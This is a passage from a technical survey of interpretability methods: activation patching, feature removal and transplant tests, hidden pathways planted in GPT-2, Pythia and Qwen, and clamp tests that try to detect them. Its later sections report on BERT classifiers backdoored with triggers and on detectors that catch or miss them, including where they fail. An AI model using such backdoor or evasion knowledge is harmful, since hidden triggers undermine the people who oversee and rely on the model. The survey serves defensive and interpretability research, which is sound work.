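*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) transplants neurons' values in both directions between runs on AI-written and human-written text. Copying AI values into a run on human-written text tests whether those values are sufficient for a probe to label the text AI-written. Copying human values into runs on AI-written text tests whether the AI values are partly necessary for that label. The study also transplants random sets of neurons and the full set. It measures only the probe's decision, so it doesn't show what the neurons do to BERT's own output.

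Tests of optimized text need similar comparisons. Running the same test on natural text shows how much the feature normally matters. Editing the state along a random direction shows how much disruption any change as large as the feature edit would cause. The random edit has to be scaled up to that size, because the state usually has almost no component along a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Copying the whole state shows what the text's state does without singling out any part of it.

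Removing a feature can have a modest effect on natural text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed SAE latents from GPT-2 on sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. The model favored the right name by 3.71 logits on average. Removing a latent for one name reduced this lead by 0.67 when that name was the right answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. Even with fifteen latents removed, the model was right on 98 percent of the prompts.

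A feature can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that several circuits may do the same job, so the others can compensate when one is changed. If removing a feature leaves an optimized text's effect intact, such compensation could be the reason.

Melamed and colleagues set units to zero in runs on garbled and natural prompts, with random units for comparison. This is close to a full removal test, but they chose the units that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. A test of optimized text would instead remove the feature the text was optimized to activate.

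### The toy model passes both tests

In the toy model with two numbers, the feature's activation is 0.6x + 0.8y, and y is 0 on all natural text. The table uses the version with a hidden pathway, where the model's output is x + max(0, y − 3).

| Test | State before | State after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from the optimized text | (1, 5) | (−1.76, 1.32) | 3 | −1.76 |
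| Remove it from the top dataset example | (4, 0) | (2.56, −1.92) | 4 | 2.56 |
| Transplant the optimized text's activation, 4.6, into natural text | (1, 0) | (3.4, 3.2) | 1 | 3.6 |
| Transplant the top example's activation, 2.4, into natural text | (1, 0) | (2.08, 1.44) | 1 | 2.08 |

Two thirds of the optimized text's output of 3 comes through the hidden pathway. Yet removal lowers the output on both texts and both transplants raise it, so a researcher could easily conclude that the feature increases the output and that the optimized text works like the natural one.

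Removal doesn't reveal this because it changes x and y together, in fixed proportions. Most of the 4.6 came from y, but the edit still subtracts 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76 from x, which started at only 1. Lowering x accounts for 2.76 of the total fall of 4.76, and closing the hidden pathway accounts for only 2.

The size of the effect is more informative than its sign. On natural text, removing the feature lowers the output by 0.6 per unit of activation, so an activation of 2.4 gives a drop of 1.44. On the optimized text, the drop is 1.03 per unit. A gap like this is a reason to look for another pathway, although a real model's response could also change with the size of the activation for harmless reasons.

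The transplant has a different weakness. It copies only the activation, so it tests the effect of that value regardless of how the optimized text reached it. A text with x = 7.67 and y = 0 would also have an activation of 4.6, so transplanting its activation would give exactly the same result, even though that text has an output of 7.67 and doesn't use the hidden pathway.

It also raises y to 3.2, which natural text never does. That is just enough to activate the hidden pathway, which adds 0.2 to the output. Using the natural activation of 2.4 is safer but still raises y to 1.44.

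The results are even more misleading if the output depends only on x. The optimized text then has an output of 1, the same as the natural text at (1, 0), so its extra activation has no effect. But transplanting that activation raises the natural text's output from 1 to 3.4, and removing it lowers the optimized text's output from 1 to −1.76. The fall is 0.6 per unit of activation, the same as on natural text, so even comparing the sizes of the effects doesn't reveal the problem. Copying the whole state does reveal it, because the output stays at 1.

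### How two useless directions make a successful patch

Makelov and colleagues derived this problem for activation patching along a single direction. Suppose two texts differ by an amount D along a direction d, but d does not affect later layers. A second direction, m, is perpendicular to d and can change the output, but both texts have the same value along it. Copying the value along d therefore does not change the output, and neither does copying the value along m, since it is already the same in both texts.

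Now combine them into v = (d + m)/√2, which has length 1:

1. The two texts' activations along v differ by D/√2.
2. The patch therefore moves the state by D/√2 along v, which means D/2 along d and D/2 along m.
3. Later layers ignore the change along d but respond to the change along m.

The patch uses a difference between the texts that had no effect on the model's output to make a change that does affect it. In the toy version that reads only x, y acts as d and x acts as m, because both texts have x = 1.

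The same thing happens in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. Patching along the sum of the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, the same as for an input of 5.

If v contains d and m in unequal amounts, the change along m is D sin α cos α, where α is the angle between v and d. This change is largest when α is 45 degrees, so a program that searches for the most effective direction will tend to mix d and m equally.

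Transformers have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden layer of each feed-forward block has 3,072 units, but the block's output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer's activation space have no effect on anything later.

### The names experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about which position holds the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

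They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They wanted patching between two sentences with the names in opposite orders to make the model choose the wrong name. They trained one direction in the middle of the feed-forward block and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on new names and sentence templates.

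The middle column shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, measured as a difference in logits. At 100 percent, the two names would be equally likely.

| What the patch replaced | Loss of preference for the right name | Predictions switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
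| Only the part that has no effect | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The model normally favors the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7 percent of that preference, measured in log odds, would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. But most of this loss depended on a part of the direction that later layers can't read, and patching the entire block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after its unread part was removed, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the names' order.

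They also trained directions in the larger GPT-2 XL to change facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. For 40 pairs of facts, the results were similar but stronger. The learned directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the unread part or patched the whole block.

### How common and how harmful is it?

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any feed-forward block between two parts of a model that communicate a feature. The block receives the feature through the residual stream, so some direction in its middle layer will vary with the feature even if the block doesn't use it. Another direction can write the feature back. When they replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even larger effect. They conclude that whether such a direction exists depends less on what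 the block has learned than on the block's position in the network.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the effect will be common but reject the word "illusion". They see the effect as a fact about how networks represent information. Some of them had developed DAS, the method under criticism, but Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

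The reply's main objection is to the test that drops the unread part of a direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the input to the output, so it should pass this test. But Wu and colleagues calculate that the unit keeps only 20 percent of its effect. When they patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

The 20 percent figure depends on how Wu and colleagues scale the part that remains. They leave it shorter than length 1, while Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse, but it restores the full output of 5. The supposedly misleading direction then passes too, because its remaining part is also (0, 2, 1)/√5. The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this network, which supports the reply's general point but not its 20 percent figure.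 The test does separate the two directions in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The direction in the feed-forward block switched only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a percentage loss of preference can look large when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the preference is gone. This isn't what happened in GPT-2, though, where the preference was strong to begin with. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the model carry the signal, so changing one may shift the odds without switching the prediction.

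The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to produce that one answer.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, their direction switched 70 percent of answers in the residual stream and 4 percent in the feed-forward block. The groups disagree about whether a direction should count as part of the model's computation when patching along it changes answers but patching the whole block doesn't. Whichever group is right, such a patch is misleading for someone who wants to know what an optimized text reveals about natural behavior.

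### Comparing a feature's effect with that of the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, judge patches along a direction against whole-state patching. Whole-state patching requires no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. In the names experiment, patching along the learned direction gave 46.7 percent, while patching the whole block gave −8 percent.

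A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the rest may push the output back. Let Δ be the difference between the two texts' states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which says how strongly the output responds to each part of the state. For small changes, patching along v changes the output by

(w · v)(v · Δ),

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. In the toy version that reads only x, patching from (1, 5) into (1, 0) along the feature raises the output by 2.4. Patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 2.4, so the whole-state effect is zero.

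With the hidden pathway, the two parts change the output by +2.6 and −2.4, which sum to +0.2, but the whole state changes it by +2. The effects don't add up because the pathway responds only after y passes 3. The feature's effect is still larger than the whole state's, which is a warning sign that the transplant has done something the original text did not.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how often patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, using six models with up to a billion parameters. They trained the directions with DAS in the usual way, to make the target answer more probable, at different layers and parts of the sentence. The direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median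 of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the whole input.

Training the direction to match the whole-state effect removed most of the excess. An untrained direction, the difference between two groups' average states, also came close to the whole-state effect on most tasks. These results are good evidence that the usual training objective causes much of the excess.

Attention accounted for about half of the excess. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the edited token, even if copying the whole state would not. Researchers can check for this by repeating the patch with the later attention patterns held at their original values.

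A larger effect than the whole state's doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the two effects together and not counting the excess as evidence about the location. If the direction has an effect but the whole state does not, they advise against concluding that the network uses that location.

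These experiments used natural sentences and trained directions, so the frequencies may not apply to optimized text. But the formula suggests a similar problem. DAS chooses v to increase the effect, while a text search holds v fixed and chooses a text with a large v · Δ. A transplant from that text into natural text can have a large effect mainly because the activation is very high. Dividing the effect by the change in activation makes the result easier to compare with transplants between natural texts.

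Whole-state patching has limits too, because copying the state at one token leaves the rest of the recipient's text in place, and later layers may not process the combination properly. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) copied the whole state at one position from a prompt that would naturally produce a particular rhyme. This lowered the original top prediction by 9.72 logits but never produced the intended rhyme, so the state at that position affected the prediction but wasn't enough to determine it.

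Mixing states from two runs can also change a model's output more than replacing the entire input does. In one sentiment task, copying the whole states at two words changed Pythia-410m's output about 1.2 times as much as full replacement did. If the two texts have the same length, researchers can avoid such mixtures by copying the states at every position in a layer. This reproduces the source text's output exactly, so running both texts and comparing their outputs gives the same figure.

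### What changes when text produces the state

Optimized text differs from these edits because the model computes every resulting state itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a vector to a model's state almost never gives a state that any prompt could produce exactly. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, such as GELU, and weights from ordinary random initialization and training. Even if someone chooses the vector to match another prompt's state at one token, the two runs almost surely differ at the next.

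The reason is that there are only countably many prompts, while the space of possible states is continuous. Similarly, adding a random real number to a whole number almost never gives another whole number, even if the number added is tiny. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an edited state is far from a reachable one, or that the model will treat it differently. Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three open models and found none, but they couldn't try every prompt.

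For optimized text, this rules out some of the problems. In the three-unit network, the second unit is zero on every input, so no text could activate it. Unlike a patch, a text also can't make later layers respond to a difference they normally ignore. If all of the text's extra activation lies in directions that nothing downstream uses, running the text will show no effect from that activation.

But a reachable state can still be very rare. Twelve tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^56 texts, of which only about 10^19 are typical of ordinary language. One of the others could activate a hidden pathway without any editing, as the text at (1, 5) does in the toy model. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs can activate the hidden pathways that their edits used in real models.

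Removal and transplant tests edit the model's activations, so they can again produce states that no text reaches. Suppose a search finds a text at (8, 0), where the feature's activation is 4.8 and y contributes nothing. Transplanting this activation into another text at (1, 0) gives (3.52, 3.36), which opens the hidden pathway even though neither text does. The test would wrongly suggest that the optimized text depends on that pathway.

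Researchers can avoid this by changing the text instead of the state. For example, they can replace the token that contributes most to the feature's activation with one that lowers it, then compare the outputs. Every state in this test comes from a real input. The new token will also change other features, so they would need to try several substitutes, including some that leave the activation high, to see whether the output changes with the feature's activation.

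## Clamping later layers to their natural range: tests with planted pathways

An edit to a model's state can activate a hidden pathway that no text in the experiment uses. Grant and colleagues examined how edits produce unnatural states and when this matters. Liu and Chen then planted hidden pathways in real models, so they knew which edits used one, and compared ways of detecting this. Their most successful test clamps later units to their range on natural text and measures how much of the model's decision disappears.

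### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

Copying a single number between two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the 1 from each gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape without this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found in measurements on Llama models that three common methods move states away from the natural distribution: adding the difference between two average states, replacing states with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and patching along directions trained with DAS.

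Such a departure is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network ignores it. Let ψ be the rest of the network and X a set of states. Grant and colleagues call a change v *behaviorally null* if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

Even then, v can mislead someone studying a layer inside ψ, because v may change that layer in ways that cancel out later.

A departure is harmful to claims about the natural mechanism if it opens a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues give a small example with a state of four numbers and three later units:

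- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. The edit adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the difference between the average A state and the average B state.

| State | Values | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
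| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The edit turns both B states into A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it does so entirely through unit 3, which is zero on every natural state. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the edited state is just as unnatural, but the units end up with exactly the values of a natural A state, so no test of later layers could detect anything unusual.

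An edit can also have effects that appear only in another context. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a separate context input. After the edit that switches on unit 3, the network still chooses A when the context input is below 0.75, but chooses C when it is above. On natural states, it chooses C only when the context input exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only with context inputs below 0.75 would not notice the difference.

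To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to the objective that DAS uses in training. For each patch, they collect natural states that have the values the patched state ĥ is supposed to have, and average them to get a target h*. The extra term, called the *counterfactual latent loss*, is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the term alone cut the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still gave the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time. The directions found this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

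Grant and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to natural states doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. An average of natural states can also be a poor target, because it may not be natural itself. In the example above, the average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network would not classify it as A.

### How to plant a pathway

Nobody knows which edits use hidden pathways in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen added their own pathways to GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They used two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An edit succeeds if it makes the model prefer the other answer. The *margin* is the difference between the two answers' logits.

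Each planted unit reads the state s at the last token in a later layer and computes

a = max(0, u · s − b),

where u is a direction and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · s on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts, like the term max(0, y − 3) in the toy model with two numbers. When an edit pushes the state one standard deviation past the threshold, the unit's signal typically shifts the margin by about 3, which multiplies the odds between the answers by 20. Each modified model has 24 such units. Half of them read directions in which natural states vary a lot, so an edit can reach them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The others read directions in which natural states hardly vary.

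The four types of pathway differ in where the signal goes:

- **Silent:** the new units write directly toward the output.
- **Hijack:** the signal feeds into one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed:** the signal spreads over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the signal spreads over 128 existing neurons, and a limit on each keeps it within its natural range. Only the combination of values is unusual.

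Silent, hijack and distributed pathways are *visible* in the sense that they can push individual units outside their natural range.

Liu and Chen determine each edit's true label by running the edit with the pathways on and then off. If the edit changes the answer only when the pathways are on, it is a *wrong-mechanism success*. They also call an edit *pathway-dominated* if the pathways supply more than half of its margin. For example, if turning the pathways off lowers an edit's margin from 4 to 1, the edit is pathway-dominated but still changes the answer. If the margin falls from 4 to −1, the edit no longer changes the answer, so it is also a wrong-mechanism success. They tested about 1.4 million edits.

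### The clamp test

Liu and Chen call their test *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*. It needs no labels and no knowledge of where a pathway might be:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For each answer, record the range that contains the middle 99.8 percent of each later neuron's values.
2. Apply the edit, and note the model's answer and its margin M.
3. Apply the edit again, but hold every later neuron to its range for that answer. A value above the range moves down to the top of it, and a value below moves up to the bottom. This gives a new margin M′.
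4. Divide the loss, M − M′, by the typical margin on natural prompts. If the margin grew, the score is zero.

A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much support for the answer as a typical natural prompt provides.

In the toy model, clamping y to its natural value of 0 cuts the optimized text's output from 3 to 1. The natural texts have outputs of 1, 3 and 4, so their median is 3 and the score is 2/3. In the version that reads only x, clamping y changes nothing and the score is zero, although the text has the same record activation.

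But the test also raises false alarms. The garbled text at (6, 0) has an output of 6, all of it through x. Since x never exceeds 4 on natural text, clamping lowers the output to 4 and again gives a score of 2/3. The test therefore can't distinguish a hidden pathway from an ordinary one that the edit has pushed beyond its natural range. A stricter version clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1 percent of natural runs. It would clamp y but not x, but it misses pathways that run through regularly active neurons.

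### How well the detectors worked

Liu and Chen measured how well each detector picked out the wrong-mechanism successes among the successful edits. They used the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. This probability is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

On the gender task, distance from natural states was worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through neighboring natural states. Both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and pathway types, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Wrong-mechanism successes were evidently closer to natural states than genuine ones. They suggest that the pathways let small edits change the decision, while genuine successes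 often needed larger edits. Reversing the detector would not be a reliable fix, because its scores on the agreement task in the Pythia models were close to 0.5.

When Liu and Chen included failed edits, distance to the fitted surface was still informative about which edits were pathway-dominated, scoring 0.53 to 0.84. But a researcher with a successful edit needs to answer a different question, whether that success is genuine.

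These results undermine a rule used by *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. The library labels a patch pernicious if it has a sizable effect and leaves the state far from natural ones. Nearly any successful patch has a sizable effect, so the label depends mostly on distance. The library uses Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural states vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, a version of this distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82.

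The clamp test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on visible pathways, for every model and both tasks. For silent pathways, this result is nearly circular, because the planted units' natural range is zero and clamping switches them off. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible types as a sanity check. The stricter version scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, as expected, because it ignores neurons in regular use.

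The clamp test was not perfect on silent pathways, probably because it measures how much margin is lost, while the label depends on whether the answer changes. For example, an edit whose margin falls from 10 to 4 loses more than one whose margin falls from 2 to −1, but the answer changes only for the second edit.

The scores also vary with the calculation and the hardware. The figures above are averages over different positions and layers, but when Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 edits for the gender task, the clamp test scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

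### When every unit stays in range

In-range pathways were much harder to detect because clamping limits each unit separately. Suppose two later units, p and q, have only three natural combinations of values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A hidden pathway adds max(0, p + q − 1) to the output. An edit that produces (1, 1) activates the pathway, but clamping has no effect because each unit is still within its natural range of 0 to 1.

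Liu and Chen tried to solve this by moving the later activations back toward natural combinations before clamping them. One variant uses the main directions in which all natural activations for the answer vary. In the example, the three natural points vary in both directions, so (1, 1) stays where it is. Another variant uses only the natural points closest to the edited one, here (1, 0) and (0, 1). It moves (1, 1) to the nearest point on the line through them, (0.5, 0.5), which closes the pathway.

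The table shows the results for in-range pathways. The last column is for the variant that uses nearby points.

| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamp test | With nearby natural points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
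| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

On the three larger models, the plain clamp test scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Using nearby points raised all six scores, but Qwen's score on the gender task was still no better than guessing. Liu and Chen consider in-range pathways an open problem.

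### Optimization finds the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models, it often found the planted pathways. For visible pathways, the table shows the share of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

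DAS used the planted pathways less on the agreement task, where Liu and Chen say the natural signal is strong. It used in-range pathways much less. These accounted for 6 to 25 percent of its successes on the gender task, even though Liu and Chen had made the signal in these pathways ten times stronger to make up for the limits.

DAS directions can trigger the planted pathways even when they are trained without them. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the original models and then used the resulting directions in the modified ones, at up to four times the normal strength. In the three larger models, 31 to 63 percent of the successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated, because strong edits overshot the planted thresholds. A text search that maximizes activation could overshoot in the same way.

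On GPT-2, they also added a penalty to the training objective, based on how far the later activations are from the main directions of natural activations for the intended answer. The penalty cut the share of DAS successes on the gender task that were dominated by visible pathways from 98.5–100 percent to 4.5–4.7 percent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, so DAS could nearly always find a direction that used the model's own mechanism.

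The penalty failed when no such direction was available. Liu and Chen ran a restricted version of DAS that had to avoid the 32 main directions of variation at the edited position and the direction DAS had found in the original model. With the penalty, this version succeeded less often on the gender task, but 92 to 100 percent of the remaining successes with visible pathways were pathway-dominated.

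A text search could use a similar penalty. EPO's score would become

f(t) − λC(t) − μD(t),

where D(t) is the distance of later activations from natural ones and μ is its weight. Unlike the fluency penalty, this term would lower the score of a plausible sentence that causes an implausible internal state. It would also favor natural activations whether or not they affect the output, so a low D would be no substitute for a causal test.

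### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran the clamp test on the original models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. For whole-state patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, their share was at most 0.8 percent for every model and task.

Restricted DAS in Qwen gave a different result. When it had to avoid the main direction of variation and the usual DAS direction, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task scored above 1. With four main directions excluded, 47 of 155 did, or about 30 percent. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 with one main direction excluded and 8 of 69 with four. All of these edits were at the last token in layer 20. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one main direction excluded scored above 1.

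Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because there is no planted pathway they could switch off to confirm them. Later layers might also react to the clamp itself, which would inflate the score. The false alarm at (6, 0) suggests that the Qwen edits may instead have pushed the ordinary mechanism beyond its normal range. The stricter version of the test flagged none of these edits, so they must involve neurons that are often active on natural prompts but went beyond their usual values. The edits were also unusually large and had wider margins than whole-state patches.

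The low numbers elsewhere are evidence only against visible pathways. In the models with planted pathways, a threshold of 1 detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways. The test also covered only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that ran through attention. For the two largest models, it covered only every second layer.

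### From edited states to optimized text

All of these experiments edited internal states and none used optimized text, so the rates above don't measure how often optimized text uses hidden pathways. Mishra and colleagues produced a similar change in a model's behavior in two ways, by adding a vector to its internal states and by putting a long series of examples in the prompt, and compared the resulting states. As the examples became more effective, the states they produced moved further from the edited ones, so text and edits can evidently reach a similar result in different ways.

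No published study appears to have run the clamp test on text optimized to activate a feature. The closest experiments use text with planted triggers. In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained BERT classifiers to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger was present. They then limited each neuron's activation to an interval based on clean text, making the intervals as narrow as possible without losing much accuracy.

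They compared this with a fluency filter, which deletes words that make a text much less predictable. The table shows how often the trigger still worked on Yelp reviews.

| Trigger | After deleting improbable words | After limiting activations |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens such as "cf" | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| The sentence "I watch this 3D movie" | 76.0% | 19.3% |
| The style of the Bible | 93.5% | 27.1% |
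| A particular sentence structure | 98.7% | 31.3% |

The filter worked fairly well against rare tokens but did little against fluent triggers, while limits on activations worked against both. This is the best direct evidence that a clamp can catch what a fluency limit misses. However, the triggers may have been easy to catch, since Yi and colleagues found that they pushed certain neurons well outside their clean range. Optimized text in an ordinary model might not push neurons that far.

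*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) had already used nearly the same score as the clamp test on image classifiers. It put upper limits on activations and measured how much of the classifier's margin disappeared. One trigger was a faint checkerboard pattern that raised activations only slightly above their clean values. With the limits alone, this trigger still worked 26 percent of the time on average. Also flagging images that lost an unusual amount of margin reduced that to less than 1 percent. A modest loss of margin can therefore be informative even if the answer doesn't change, as long as clean inputs lose very little.

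### Running the clamp test on optimized text

The test needs an output with a measurable margin. For a feature that makes "dog" more likely, this could be the logit of "dog" minus that of its strongest rival. A feature with no clear effect on the output has no suitable margin. With an output chosen, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect natural passages that activate the feature and lead to the same output. As in the layer-similarity test, they should match the optimized text in length and position.
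2. Use most of the passages to find each later neuron's natural range, and set the rest aside.
3. Run the optimized text with and without the clamp, and calculate the score.
4. Do the same for the passages set aside, and for natural passages with their words shuffled.
5. Remove the feature's contribution and repeat both runs on the optimized text. If the feature makes a large difference without the clamp but not with it, its effect depends on unnatural activity in later layers.

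The held-out passages are necessary because the clamp changes some neurons even on natural text. For an edit in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, the clamp covers nine later layers with 3,072 neurons each. If each neuron has a 0.2 percent chance of being outside its range, the clamp will change about 55 of them on a typical new passage. Liu and Chen calculated their ranges from the same templated prompts that they edited, and they note that separate natural text would be a stricter reference.

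Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts produce distinctive activations, so the clamp will probably change many neurons unrelated to the feature. The shuffled passages show how much of the loss comes from these unrelated changes. The clamp should also cover every position in the text. Liu and Chen could clamp only the last token because the rest of their prompts were natural, but any token in an optimized text can be odd, and attention carries its effects to later tokens.

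A record activation is likely to cause the false alarm seen at (6, 0). Texts from earlier in the search, when activations were still in the natural range, would again be a useful check. If those texts also lose much of their margin, overshoot of the feature itself is a less likely explanation.

Clamping later layers tests only the feature's effect. To test whether the text activates the feature naturally, researchers could clamp the layers before the feature and measure its activation instead of the output. In the toy model, holding y at 0 cuts the optimized text's activation from 4.6 to 0.6. A large drop like this would mean the text is a poor guide to what normally activates the feature.

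The choice of natural passages also determines what counts as unusual. The sentence about shingles would probably keep its effect on "rash" if the reference set included medical writing, but might lose it if the set contained only political news. A narrow set can make any unfamiliar topic look suspicious, while a broad one allows every pathway the model uses on any kind of text.

The set also has to be large. A range that leaves out 0.1 percent of values at each end needs thousands of passages, because with only 1,000, each limit would depend on one or two extreme values. Collecting thousands of passages is feasible for common features. For example, *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper on keeping chatbots in character, used 912,000 responses to find the typical range of a single direction. Finding enough passages is much harder for a rare feature, especially if they also have to lead to the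 same output.

Finally, the passages must not use the hidden pathway. If even 1 percent of them do, the recorded range will include the values the pathway produces, and the clamp will leave it open. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a test that tolerates more contamination. The test makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the losses on trusted inputs. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both.

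This test scored at least 0.98 on language models with planted triggers, on the same scale as the detectors above. Four activation-based detectors scored 0.45 to 0.76 on one of these models, which responded to biographies of software engineers. The test's performance declined gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted inputs contained the trigger. Because the test doesn't look at activations, it might also detect in-range pathways, but Keenan and colleagues did not try it on those or on optimized text. Results on planted triggers may not carry over to these cases. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many activation-based detectors on models trained to behave differently in different contexts, and none worked across all models and tasks.
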